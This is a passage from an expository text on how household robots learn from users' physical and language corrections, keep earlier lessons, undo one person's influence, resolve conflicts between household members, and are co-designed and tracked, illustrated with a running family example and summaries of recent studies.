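In the tea example, the lower weight on speed does no harm as long as speed and distance from the laptop are the only features, because the robot's choice then depends only on the ratio between the two weights. But suppose the robot also gives quiet a weight of 0.42, and Wim calls for a towel. A fast trip scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for quiet, while a slow one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Before Petra's correction, the fast trip has the higher weighted total, 1.03 to 0.98. After two updates, the slow trip has the higher total, 0.86 to 0.85, so Petra's correction to the teacup's position also makes Wim wait longer for his towel.

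Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tried to limit this kind of unintended learning. In their example, someone pulls the robot's arm down to bring a cup closer to the table and accidentally tilts the cup. The robot should learn to hold the cup lower, but not to tilt it. They therefore update only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. In Petra's case, this is distance from the laptop, so the weights become 1.0 and 0.4, with the speed weight unchanged.

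The restriction made no difference when a simulated person gave perfect corrections. When her pushes were noisy and tended to pull the arm toward her own body, she had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments per task if it updated every weight. With the restriction, the average fell to 3.56 because she spent less effort undoing what she had taught by accident.

Losey and colleagues then compared the two versions with twelve people. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high but at the right angle. In the other, both height and angle were wrong. The restricted robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks, and people felt less need to undo their own corrections. When both features were wrong, its final weights were also more accurate. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but significantly worse at learning the right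 height. There was no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed.

The restriction can fail if the largest change isn't the one the person intended. Suppose Petra moves the arm clumsily, so that the corrected path scores 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for distance. Speed has changed by 0.5 and distance by 0.4, so the robot lowers the weight on speed to 0.75 and learns nothing about the laptop. It would bring the next cup more slowly, perhaps still over the keyboard.

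Both versions also treat each push as separate evidence, although people sometimes need several pushes to make one correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot learn from the whole sequence. In its example, robot arms carrying a bag have to avoid some cabinets without squashing the bag. If someone pushes one arm and then the other, the first push alone might look like a request to squash the bag.

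### Editing the features themselves

A robot with no feature for laptops cannot learn from pushes to avoid them. It can only change the weights of the features it has, so it might attribute Petra's push to her distance from the cup. Bajcsy et al. and Losey et al. both assume that the robot already has the relevant features.

FLEX, the method introduced in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses language to change the list of features. A person types a correction, and a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) makes up to three kinds of edit:

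- *Add* creates a missing feature, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
- *Generalize* broadens a feature that is too narrow, for instance from laptops to all electronic devices.
- *Mask* removes a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance from a bowl.

The sentence determines what the robot takes into account, but a person still has to demonstrate how much each thing matters. FLEX learns the weights from these demonstrations.

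The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE only adds features. Mask-From-Exhaustive (MFE) starts with a long list of features and removes those that seem irrelevant. The unscaffolded method asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. The researchers tested each method in seven simple navigation scenarios, scoring it from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 in every scenario. The other methods matched it in some scenarios, but their lowest averages were 0.59 (ALGAE), 0.43 (MFE) and 0.64 (unscaffolded). The scenarios covered every combination of FLEX's three edits, so ALGAE and MFE were bound to do badly in some of them. The unscaffolded method is a fairer comparison because it could make all three edits.

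A harder test used a simulated arm and a sequence of five corrections, each building on the last. In one version, the arm carries coffee for someone who wants it kept away from all electronics:

| Stage | On the table | What the person says | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | Go near the bowl (a mistake, since the bowl doesn't matter) | Add the bowl |
| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | Don't spill on the laptop | Add the laptop |
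| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | Ignore the bowl | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | Good, keep avoiding the laptop | None |
| 5 | The phone alone | Don't spill on the phone either | Generalize from laptops to electronics |

At stage 4, the robot behaves perfectly, but its path avoids the phone only because the phone is beside the laptop. The robot has no feature for phones, and an observer could not tell this from its behaviour. When the laptop is gone at stage 5, the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

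Such faults can stay hidden because many sets of features produce the same path in one scene. A correction removes the sets that fail in that scene, but the one that remains may still fail in another. The mistake at stage 1 shows that an old correction can also cause problems later. Going near the bowl was harmless until the bowl and the laptop were in the same place, when one feature drew the cup in and the other pushed it away.

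The same could happen to Joan. Suppose she tells the robot to leave her glasses alone. She always puts them on her library book, so the robot learns to leave alone whatever is on the book. The correction seems to work for three weeks. Then Petra returns the book, Joan puts her glasses on the bare table, and the robot puts them in the drawer. It would look to her as if the robot had forgotten, but it never learned what she meant.

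Across the coffee task and two similar ones, FLEX learned the correct preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well on earlier and later stages. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features. In separate tests of each kind of edit, FLEX's error rate was 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for masking. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. A wrong edit won't always change what the robot does, but a household could accumulate quite a few over months.

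Twelve people, five of them new to robots, also tried FLEX, ALGAE and MFE in simulation. They typed five corrections for each method to convey a preference the researchers had chosen. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant. They also rated it higher than ALGAE for task performance and for avoiding unintended changes, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a real robot arm, and FLEX again learned the right preference by the end of the sequence. The experiment shows that FLEX can learn from corrections written by ordinary people, but it did not test whether they could also supply the demonstrations.

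FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers acknowledge breaks down for personal or unusual preferences. Most people would agree that coffee is bad for electronics, but if Joan says "leave my glasses where they are", a model might generalize from glasses to all personal belongings, and the robot would stop picking up Sam's socks. FLEX also ignores what a sentence implies about weights. If Petra asks the robot to stay even further from her laptop, FLEX already has the right feature and doesn't use the word "further".

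### Keeping earlier lessons

A robot can understand a correction and still forget it while learning something else. *Continual learning* means learning new things over time without forgetting earlier ones. This is difficult for neural networks because they store everything they have learned in one shared set of weights, so training on a new example also changes weights that earlier lessons depend on.

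A model with two weights shows how this happens. The robot scores each object by adding one weight if it is shiny and another if it has lenses. A score of 1 means leave the object alone, and 0 means clear it away. Both weights start at zero. Joan teaches the robot to leave her glasses, which are shiny and have lenses, so training raises both weights to 0.5 and the glasses score 1. Petra then teaches it to clear away Sam's sweet wrappers, which are shiny but have no lenses, so training lowers the weight for shiny objects to 0. The wrappers now score 0, as they should, but the glasses' score has dropped to 0.5, even though nobody corrected the robot about them.

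The robot could have kept both lessons with a weight of 0 for shiny objects and 1 for lenses. It missed this solution because it trained only on the latest lesson. It would have found these weights if it had trained on the glasses and the wrappers together. Mixing old examples into new training is called *replay*, and it is a common remedy for forgetting.

The rule for learning from pushes loses information differently, because it adds up the effects of all pushes. An early push never fades, but later ones can cancel it out. If Petra's pushes keep accidentally lowering the weight on speed, they could eventually outweigh a deliberate request from Wim to hurry.

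In two studies, people taught a continually learning robot over several sessions. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants imagined that Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, was their own household robot. They taught it five household objects in each of five sessions by showing them to its camera. They could then ask it to find objects from that session or earlier ones. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) used a similar procedure, but from the third session on, participants could bring up to two of their own objects to each session.

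Testing earlier objects matters because by the fifth session they make up 20 of the 25. A robot could recognise all five of that day's objects and have forgotten the rest. Participants in these studies had a reason to check, but a family that has just taught the robot about sweet wrappers is unlikely to test it on glasses. If the robot had forgotten the glasses, the family would find out only when Joan next needed them to read.

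Replay can also create a privacy problem in a home. To practise on old examples, the robot has to keep them or be able to recreate them. If it learned from its camera, those examples may include pictures of Joan's bedroom at night. She may want the robot to delete them, even though it still needs them to remember how she wants it to behave there.

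## Undoing a correction and settling conflicts between users

Deleting someone's data from a robot doesn't necessarily delete that person's influence, especially if several people have corrected the robot. Suppose Wim takes a job in another town in June and asks the family to remove what the robot learned from him. They could delete his corrections, but the others have spent months correcting behaviour that his corrections had already influenced.

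Take a single number, the distance in metres that the robot keeps from Joan's chair. Petra wants 1.0, and each push moves the robot 30% of the way from what it would have done to what she wants. If the robot would have kept no distance at all, the log records a correction to 0.3. If Wim had already taught it to keep 0.5, the log records

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.65

Wim's teaching accounts for 0.35 of this, but the record is under Petra's name, so deleting his records does not remove it. If Petra had taken over driving the robot, the log would record 1.0 either way. Wim could still have affected which corrections she made, since she had no reason to correct anything he had already fixed.

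### The robot that never met Wim

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested how completely one person's influence on a robot can be removed. They compared each attempt with the *counterfactual policy*, the policy the robot would have if that person had never taken part. Training on everyone else's records doesn't necessarily produce this policy, because without that person the robot would have behaved differently and the others would have corrected it at different moments. A family can't compute the counterfactual policy because they would have to live through the same months again. Pathak and Krishna could compute it because their users were computer programs.

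In one simulated task, a robot carries an object through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In the other, an arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. The users disagree about which route to take, where to put the object and how fast to move. For example, user A prefers the low gap, while B and C prefer the high one.

The robot first learns from 200 demonstrations. The three users then take turns, with four sessions each. In a session, one user watches ten attempts and corrects what they dislike. The robot then trains on the new corrections, older corrections and the original demonstrations together. Some users take over and finish the attempt themselves, while others make partial corrections, as Petra does with her 30% push. After each session, the robot logs who corrected it and when, what they did, what it would have done without the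 correction, and the settings and random seed of the training update.

Pathak and Krishna compared several ways to remove a user, including these:

- *One-pass retraining* starts from the original policy and trains once on everyone else's corrections, mixed together.
- *Ordered replay* repeats everyone else's training sessions in their original order, with the same random seeds.
- *Relabelled replay* also rebuilds each partial correction by adding the recorded push to what the replayed robot would have done.

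To compare two policies, they gave both the same 1,000 situations and averaged how far their actions differed. The share of influence left is

r = distance from the counterfactual policy after removal ÷ distance before removal

If r is 1, the method has removed nothing. Even a perfect method wouldn't bring r to 0, because training is random and two runs of the same deployment produce slightly different policies. The typical difference between such runs is the *noise floor*. Dividing the noise floor by the distance before removal gives r_min, roughly the best result to expect, so the useful figure is r - r_min. For example, if the distance is 5 before removal and 4.5 after, and the noise floor is 4, then r is 0.9, r_min is 0.8, and 0.1 of the influence is left beyond what noise explains.

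| Task and correction | Distance after ordered replay (1 = noise floor) | Influence left after ordered replay | Influence left after one-pass retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, takeover | 0.91 | -0.09 | 0.15 |
| Delivery, 30% push | 1.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Arm, takeover | 0.90 | -0.04 | 0.03 |
| Arm, 30% push | 1.69 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

After takeovers, ordered replay came as close to the counterfactual policy as training noise allowed. Its figures can fall slightly below zero because it exactly repeats the sessions from before the removed user arrived, which avoids some of that noise.

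One-pass retraining did worse on the delivery task, ending 1.30 noise floors from the counterfactual policy, mainly because mixing the sessions together loses their order. The deployed robot trained on the latest sessions last, and shuffling the sessions in a replay also moved the result away from the counterfactual policy. In the household, if Petra asked for slow deliveries in February and fast ones in May, one-pass retraining would lose the fact that she had changed her mind. Users' influence on one another's corrections did not explain the delivery result. When Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original robot, which removed this influence, one-pass retraining still ended 1.30 noise floors away, though the same change reduced the error on the arm by about a quarter.

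### Why partial corrections are harder to remove

No method that Pathak and Krishna tested recovered the counterfactual policy when users made partial corrections of intermediate strength. On the delivery task, ordered replay ended further from that policy than noise could explain when pushes moved the robot between 20% and 60% of the way. It did as well as noise allowed at 10% and also at 80% or more, where little of the robot's own action remains in the record.

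Relabelling can still get a correction wrong, as Petra's push shows. In the log, she moved the robot by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. Without Wim the robot would have started at 0, so relabelling applies the same shift from there and changes her correction to 0.15. But Petra moves the robot 30% of the way to 1.0, so her real correction would have been 0.3. Relabelling is closer to this than the original record is, yet in the experiments it did worse than plain ordered replay at every correction strength. This may be because errors build up, since each rebuilt correction depends on a policy trained on earlier rebuilt ones.

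Pathak and Krishna also tried relabelling with the users' true preferences, which no real operator would have. For pushes of up to 30%, this removed 43 to 64% of the excess habits that ordered replay had left behind. But it hardly brought the robot's actions closer to the counterfactual policy, because the removed user had also changed which situations the others corrected. If Wim taught the robot to go behind the sofa, Petra's corrections are all about the space behind it, and the log has no evidence of how she would have corrected a robot that went in front.

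Quicker methods made the robot arm worse at its task. Training it to fit the removed user's corrections less closely lowered its success rate from 76% to 54%. Deleting a user's add-on lowered the success rate to 2% in another version, which trained a separate add-on network on each user's corrections. Separate networks should have made removal easy, but they had come to depend on each other during training.

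### Carrying on without someone

A family could instead stop accepting corrections from one person and let the others keep correcting the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a harmful user, H, who taught the robot to put objects down outside the goal area. That habit soon faded because the remaining users corrected it every time.

H's choice of gap lasted longer. At first the robot used H's preferred gap 66 percentage points more often than the counterfactual robot did. The difference fell to 18 points after two rounds without H, but was still 10 points, or 15% of its original size, after eight, even though both remaining users preferred the other gap. The robot's stored data still included H's old corrections, which it reused whenever it trained. Once the researchers deleted them, the difference fell to 1 point. Deleting someone's data may therefore not be enough to remove their influence,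 but keeping it can make an unwanted habit persist.

Before undoing anything, a household might want to know who taught the robot a particular behaviour. Pathak and Krishna tried to rank six users by influence, removing each in turn by ordered replay. The correlation with the true ranking was only 0.25 for takeovers and 0.32 for partial corrections, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Counting each person's relevant corrections did about as well, at 0.24 and 0.25. When one of three users was clearly harmful, however, replay ranked that user as the most influential in 85 to 95% of runs. A household might therefore be able to use the log to identify a visitor who taught the robot to drop cups, but couldn't reliably use it to settle an argument between Petra and Wim about who made the robot slow.

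These experiments involved small neural networks and scripted users who never changed their minds. Real people are less consistent and mix takeovers with pushes. The effects were also small. Before any removal, the robot was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual policy, so in some conditions there was hardly any influence to detect. An operator also has no counterfactual robot to compare the result with.

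### Changed behaviour can leave traces of the data

In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove the effects of bad demonstrations from a real robot arm. They trained the arm to move a cup using 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place, and then treated those 30 as data that someone had asked to remove. The arm succeeded in 5 of 20 trials before any removal and in all 20 after retraining without the bad demonstrations. It succeeded in 18 after an edit that took less work than retraining and changed the arm's actions at the moments where the bad demonstrations went wrong.

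The arm's behaviour had nearly recovered, but a statistical test could still detect that it had learned from the removed demonstrations. The test checks whether a policy fits particular demonstrations unusually well. It separated the removed demonstrations perfectly from ones the policy had never trained on, just as it had before the edit. The edit had fixed the harmful moments, which made up 8.6% of the removed data, but the policy still retained the rest of what it had memorised. Another method prevented this test from detecting the removed data in one training run, but the policy's behaviour moved further from that of a retrained robot.

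It might be enough for Wim if the robot stops acting on his corrections, but not if he objects to the company having used his data at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues add that passing their tests would not prove legal compliance.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to distrust quick edits. When a language model is trained in several stages, the result of a quick edit depends on the order of those stages, so matching a retrained model can be impossible. The argument doesn't cover methods that use the remaining data, such as ordered replay.

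A robot that behaves as if one person had never taught it may not be what the remaining people want. If Wim taught the robot to stay away from Joan's chair, removing his influence could bring it close enough for her to trip over. Joan should be able to keep the robot away by asking for this herself, but then the robot needs a way to decide whose request counts when people disagree.

### Separate profiles and combined scores

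Even recent AI models have trouble with competing requests. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models controlling a simulated household robot in 750 short episodes. Every frontier model did worst on the set involving several people. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of those episodes, compared with 83.5% overall, and negotiation was among the lowest-scoring skills. The researchers designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so we can infer little from these scores about conflicts in which two reasonable people want incompatible things.

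The simplest way to handle disagreement is to keep a separate profile for each person. This works if the robot can serve them separately, for instance by bringing Petra's tea quickly and Joan's slowly. But when it passes both of them in the hall, it can move at only one speed.

The robot could instead combine everyone's ratings into one score. Suppose the household and the new carer rate two speeds from 1 to 10:

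| Speed | Petra | Sam | Carer | Joan | Average | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.75 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Slow | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.3 |

The fast robot has the higher average rating. The slow one ranks higher if the household gives priority to the person who is worst off, or uses the geometric mean, which penalises very unequal ratings. Choosing between these measures means deciding whose interests count most.

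In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared separate and shared policies using versions of all three measures. Thirty simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 short movements of a simulated walking or running robot as good or bad. A single policy for everyone worked poorly for users with unusual preferences, while separate policies had too little training data. Training one policy for each of three or five groups of users with similar preferences gave better results on all three measures when the labels were accurate, and this largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

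A manufacturer could use this method to group Joan with other people who like slow robots, so she would have to give the robot less feedback. But the method assigns one policy to each person, so it doesn't determine which policy the robot should follow when Joan and Petra are both in the hall.

### Who has the authority to correct the robot

Another option is to give each person authority over different matters. Joan could decide who enters her bedroom, while her carer decides how the robot helps with lifting. Petra wouldn't have the final say over Joan's care just because she owns the robot.

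Software may implicitly give one user authority over another if its designers don't assign authority openly. When someone interrupts a task with a command, *COMMET* uses a language model to predict how the robot's user would want to resolve the conflict, based on five earlier examples. The person interrupting does not contribute to those examples. If Petra provided them, the robot would handle Joan's requests as Petra prefers.

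Authority over a robot's settings can also fail when the person who relies on the robot doesn't know about a change. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examines what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts their memory. It warns that relatives may change settings without that person's knowledge, and that some people may follow the robot even if they know about the change. If Petra moves Joan's medicine reminder by an hour and forgets to tell her, Joan may conclude that her memory is failing. The study calls for access controls that prevent unintended changes to other people's settings, but notes that rigid controls may be impractical at home. For example, if only Petra can change the reminder, Joan can't correct a mistake while her daughter is at work.

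### Weighing people's reasons

A robot could also settle a conflict by comparing people's reasons instead of their rank. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* applies this to a robot that guides an older person through balance and walking tests. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the older person may disagree about whether to repeat it.

Each option and each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, here 0.5. Arguments can support or attack an option, or one another. To find an option's strength, the robot subtracts the total strength of the arguments against it from the total for it, which gives E. If E is positive, the strength is

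score + (1 - score) × E² / (1 + E²)

If E is negative, the robot instead subtracts score × E² / (1 + E²) from the score.

Suppose the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the test, for example that people often misunderstand it the first time, and the other person says she is short of time. E is then 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5, so repeating has a strength of 0.6, against 0.4 for not repeating, and the robot decides to repeat the test. Then she loses her balance. This activates an argument about the risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6, and E drops to -0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating 0.505, so the robot decides not to repeat the test.

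People can inspect and dispute this reasoning, and the robot can take a new argument into account without retraining. Removal is also much easier than in a trained policy, because the robot recalculates the strengths from the remaining arguments. But the result here depends on a margin of 0.01 and on scores that somebody chose. A person can also gain an advantage by listing more arguments. Giving extra weight to caregivers' arguments about health might improve some decisions, but the researchers warn that it could put caregivers' preferences ahead of the care recipient's autonomy. Their examples cover a single session, and they leave tests with real conflicts and long-term use to later work.

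### Negotiating an interruption

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that decides whom to serve by negotiating with itself on behalf of two people. In the paper's example, a robot in a shopping mall is taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to guide him to a pharmacy.

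Alice and Bob have each told the robot how much priority different groups should get, from 1 to 5. Alice gives 4 to people with small children, 3 to people in urgent need and 2 to elderly people. Bob gives these groups 5, 3 and 4. The robot judges each person's claim by the other person's values:

1. Bob interrupted, so the robot presents his request first and reveals that he is elderly. By Alice's values this is worth 2, while her own situation is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so her side rejects it.
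2. The robot then presents Alice's request and reveals that she has a child with her. By Bob's values this is worth 5, and his own situation is worth 4, so his side accepts.

The robot carries on to the bathroom. If it had revealed only Alice's urgency in the second step, Bob's side would have valued it at 3 and quit because it had nothing more to reveal. In that case the robot can fall back on first come, first served, which also favours Alice.

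Reichert and colleagues tested the system on 90 cases involving ten invented users. Every decision matched the outcome they had worked out by hand, and in a separate speed test most decisions took between 1 and 1.6 seconds. These tests do not show whether people would find the decisions fair. The system also relies on people cooperating. For example, Bob could give elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1, so that his side would rarely accept anyone else's claim.

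Fairness is harder in a home because the same conflicts can recur. If Sam and Joan often call the robot at the same time, their rankings might favour Joan every time. Even if they all agree that she should usually come first, Sam would have good reason to object if he never got a turn. The robot can't take this into account because it has no record of who gave way last time. It deletes personal data once it no longer needs them for the negotiation or the task.

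### What the log reveals

Deleting such data protects strangers in a mall, where the robot may never meet the same two people again. A household needs some record if it wants to reverse a change, find out who made it or share the robot's time fairly. But that record can be very revealing. If Wim corrected how the robot brought towels at eleven and again at four, the log shows that Joan needed help twice that night, so she has an interest in Wim's records even though she never made the corrections.

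Pathak and Krishna point out that if someone wants to remove a person's influence, the log still contains that person's records, and every copy of the policy saved after that person's first session still reflects them. They recommend deleting those records and copies once the replay is finished. The household needn't store intermediate copies, because replay can start from the original policy. Even so, some of Wim's influence would remain in other people's records, such as Petra's correction to 0.65.

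Deleting old records on a schedule would limit what people could learn from the log, but also which corrections the family could undo. Suppose they save a copy of the policy at the end of March, delete all earlier corrections and stop training on them. They could later undo the corrections of a carer who started in April by starting from the saved copy and replaying the later sessions without that carer's corrections. They couldn't undo what Wim taught the robot in January, because the saved policy already includes it. The robot would also lose the old examples that keep it from forgetting earlier lessons, so it might start putting Joan's glasses in the drawer again.

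## Designing a robot to be lived with and corrected

Whether the family can undo Wim's corrections in June depends on decisions the manufacturer made before January, such as whether the robot keeps a copy of its original policy. The manufacturer also decided who can open the settings menu, how the robot recognises the person speaking to it, and where it stores what it has learned. If Joan later objects to one of these decisions, the family may have to replace the robot to change it.

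### Whom to ask, and when to ask again

Designers often start by asking future users what they want. At the University of New Hampshire, Momotaz Begum's robotics lab asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units what kind of robot they would like as a companion at home. Fortune (2026) reports that many preferred designs resembling pets. Such answers help designers choose a robot's shape, but future users can't yet say what living with it is like. In December, Joan could have told the manufacturer that she had poor sight and read every afternoon, but not that a robot shouldn't put her glasses in a drawer, because no robot had ever done that.

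In *co-design*, future users help shape a product from the beginning, instead of only testing a finished version. Repeated co-design would bring the same people back after they had lived with the robot. The manufacturer might meet the household before delivery, again after two months, when the novelty has probably faded, and again when something changes, such as Wim leaving. At each later meeting, people could reconsider what they had asked for.

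The manufacturer should consult the same people each time. With a new group, it couldn't tell whether living with the robot had changed people's minds or the new group had wanted something different all along. It should also invite people who have stopped using the robot, since they may have the best reasons to object. But meetings take time, and people who attend many of them may come to think more like designers than like other users.

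In *Robots that Evolve with Us*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a whole lifetime in one 90-minute workshop, which they ran once with 15 adults aged 21 to 32 and once with 8 adults aged 66 to 81. Participants assembled or sketched a robot companion for a child, then reconfigured the same robot for adulthood and old age. They used interchangeable heads, arms, upper bodies and lower bodies from a 2025 design proposal that offered no method for involving users. They could also leave parts out or invent new ones. Many began with a humanlike robot, then stacked several heads on it or removed its legs.

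Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning Modular Co-Design in Future HRI Design Research*, give examples of the results. One participant's robot for a child had a tablet for a head, to show cartoons, and soft arms for hugging. For old age, a participant wanted a box to carry medicine, water and food. Participants often said that the robot would still be the same companion if it kept a meaningful part, such as its face or its memory. (This paper also reports on 15 younger and 8 older adults, so it probably isn't independent evidence.)

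Chen and colleagues conclude that users should be able to understand what a module does, what else it affects and how to undo a change. This applies revisability to hardware. If Petra fits a longer arm so the robot can reach the top shelf, she needs to know that the arm will also swing past Joan's chair, and to be able to put the old one back.

Nobody in these workshops lived with the robot they designed. The younger adults had to imagine being old, and the older adults had to remember being children. Participants said they would rather replace a part than throw a whole robot away, but none of them had to find or pay for one. The workshops are therefore good evidence that people can imagine one robot serving several stages of life, but weak evidence that they would keep it that long.

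A home trial can also reveal work that people wouldn't think to mention in a workshop. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) cites earlier research which found that owners of the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, had to tidy up before it could work properly. If Petra has to clear a path before the tidying robot can start, some of the work credited to the robot in the six o'clock count is hers.

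### What people can change after delivery

Some of people's needs will change after the robot arrives, however often designers consult them. In *A Cloud-based Robot System for Long-term Interaction*, Kaptein, Kiefer and colleagues propose four principles for building a robot that can adapt to these changes. They applied the principles in PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), which taught children with type 1 diabetes to manage their condition.

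The project held co-design sessions with children and caregivers, and tested versions in short pilots over three years. The researchers then wanted to leave the software unchanged during the long trial, so what the children discovered by living with the robot could improve only a later version. Health professionals could still change each child's settings.

The trial involved 48 children aged 6 to 14 in the Netherlands and Italy, who each used PAL for two and a half to three months. They met a Nao robot in hospitals and at camps. At home they used an animated version on a tablet, because giving every child a robot would have cost too much. On average they logged in 19 times for about 13 minutes each time, or roughly four hours in total. One child logged in once and another 55 times.

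| Principle | How PAL applied it | What it makes easier to change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-based control | Remote servers chose what the robot or avatar said and did | Staff could adjust a child's goals without visiting | It needs working servers and sends personal data out of the home |
| Modularity | Separate modules handled dialogue, movement and games, and exchanged messages | Developers could replace or switch off some modules without disrupting the rest | Modules that depend on each other still need coordination |
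| Common knowledge base | All modules used the same definitions of goals, tasks and people | One new entry could affect every module that used it | A wrong entry could spread just as widely |
| Hybrid artificial intelligence | Written rules guided dialogue, and machine learning helped choose quiz topics | Staff could change a stated rule without retraining anything | Experts have to write and maintain the rules |

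The common knowledge base matters most for Joan's glasses. Her robot's dialogue software may record her complaint and produce an apology without passing the complaint to the software that plans its tidying. Modularity alone could make this fault more likely, because it separates the dialogue software from the planning software. If both used the same entry, "leave the glasses where they are" would change the robot's actions as well as its words.

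Modularity also has limits within a conversation. Kaptein and colleagues found that a robot can't simply break off a dialogue to do something else, because people may find it impolite or untrustworthy. The urgency of the other task has to determine how gracefully the robot ends the conversation. For example, it could finish its sentence to Sam before fetching a towel, but should stop talking at once if Joan falls.

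Hybrid artificial intelligence can greatly reduce how much people have to teach a robot. PAL needed to estimate how much each child understood about many topics. Asking 20 questions per topic would have required more than 580 answers, and the estimates might still have been inaccurate. The researchers reduced this problem by using data from earlier users and letting a health professional set the child's starting level. Similarly, Joan's robot could ask her where her glasses belong and store the answer as a rule, rather than spend weeks inferring it.

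PAL gave different people different amounts of control. Children, parents and health professionals chose the learning goals together, but only the professionals could change them in the system. Parents could monitor their child's progress, but what they could see depended on an agreement with the child. The child could press a question mark to find out why the robot had suggested an activity. The robot might answer that it was asking a quiz question because it hoped the child would learn when to ask for help with diabetes.

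Such an explanation can help a child object to the right thing, but she still has to persuade an adult to change it. That seems reasonable for medical goals, where a child's mistake could be dangerous, but it would be hard to justify for the robot's jokes or the time of day it starts talking. A household robot shouldn't require Petra's password for every setting just because a few need protection.

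Kaptein and colleagues report that, in a randomised comparison, children who used the system gained more diabetes knowledge than children who received the usual care. The comparison tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much any of the four principles contributed.

PAL was available more than 95% of the time, but it could still have been unavailable for about nine days over six months. A child can go without quizzes for that long, but a family must be able to stop a robot arm immediately, so the stop button and basic corrections have to work without a connection.

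### How the robot keeps track of people

Settings that don't apply to everyone only help if the robot knows who it is dealing with. *RoboCafé in the Open* describes how often a robot misidentified customers even though they had all typed in a name.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a robot arm that made coffee and used language models to talk with customers. It operated in a university building on weekdays for three weeks. The researchers excluded three of the 15 days because of setup errors, such as a blank ordering screen. Over the remaining 12 days, 108 customers placed 148 orders.

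Customers identified themselves to the robot by typing a name and an email address on a touchscreen. The researchers didn't use face recognition because they had concerns about consent and data storage in a public place. After each conversation, a language model summarised the order and the topics discussed, and the system filed the summary under their email address. If someone later entered the same address, the robot greeted them as a returning customer.

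Fifteen people made 40 return visits. The robot recognised them on 16 visits and missed them on 24, when they entered a new address or mistyped the old one. It also once matched a customer to someone else's address. The method worked less well than the 16 successes suggest, because only 11 involved a properly formed address. On the other five visits, people had presumably typed the same gibberish as before. The most frequent customer typed different gibberish every time, so the robot never recognised that person.

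People spoke less on return visits. The robot responded to six things people said on a typical first visit, compared with between zero and one on a typical return visit. The novelty may have faded, but the robot's behaviour had changed too. On some days it made small talk, while on others it kept to the order and ignored most other remarks. All the small-talk days fell in the first two weeks, so return visits were probably more likely to fall on days when the robot was less talkative. Three customers also made 22 of the 40 return visits.

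The software assumed one customer per conversation, but 46% of orders involved a group. Groups talked to the robot much more than lone customers did, and it couldn't tell who was speaking. In one case, five people from the same group ordered within 16 minutes, and the robot started five separate conversations even though the group had been there throughout.

Another customer told the robot to stop talking. When it replied, the customer turned down its speaker volume. The robot kept answering people without detecting that nobody could hear it. The correction worked, but the volume stayed down after the customer left, which silenced the robot for other customers too.

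From these failures the researchers derived four requirements, which would also apply in a home:

| Requirement | What went wrong in the café | What could go wrong in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual interaction state: keep track of who is taking part | The robot couldn't tell group members apart | Petra tells Sam to "put that down", and the robot drops a cup |
| Persistent person grounding: establish who someone is before using memories of them | It missed 24 of 40 return visits | It applies Petra's preferred speed when walking beside Joan |
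| Explicit interaction life-cycle management: separate a social encounter from a single task | It treated one group's visit as five unrelated conversations | It discards Joan's request when it finishes tidying, though she is still talking |
| Interaction observability: check whether its actions reach people | It kept talking with the sound off | It asks Joan a question she can't hear and treats her silence as consent |

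The researchers haven't yet shown that a robot built to these requirements would avoid the failures. They had to work out who was present by watching video afterwards, but a robot would need to identify those people during the conversation.

A robot can tell four people apart more easily than 108, but its mistakes at home can matter more. In *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed a man who had inherited his late mother's aibo, Sony's robot dog. He looked so much like her that the dog mistook him for her and kept coming back to him, as if searching for her. He and his wife found this so painful that they erased all the dog's memories, which stopped the behaviour but also gave it a new birthday and removed everything else it had learned.

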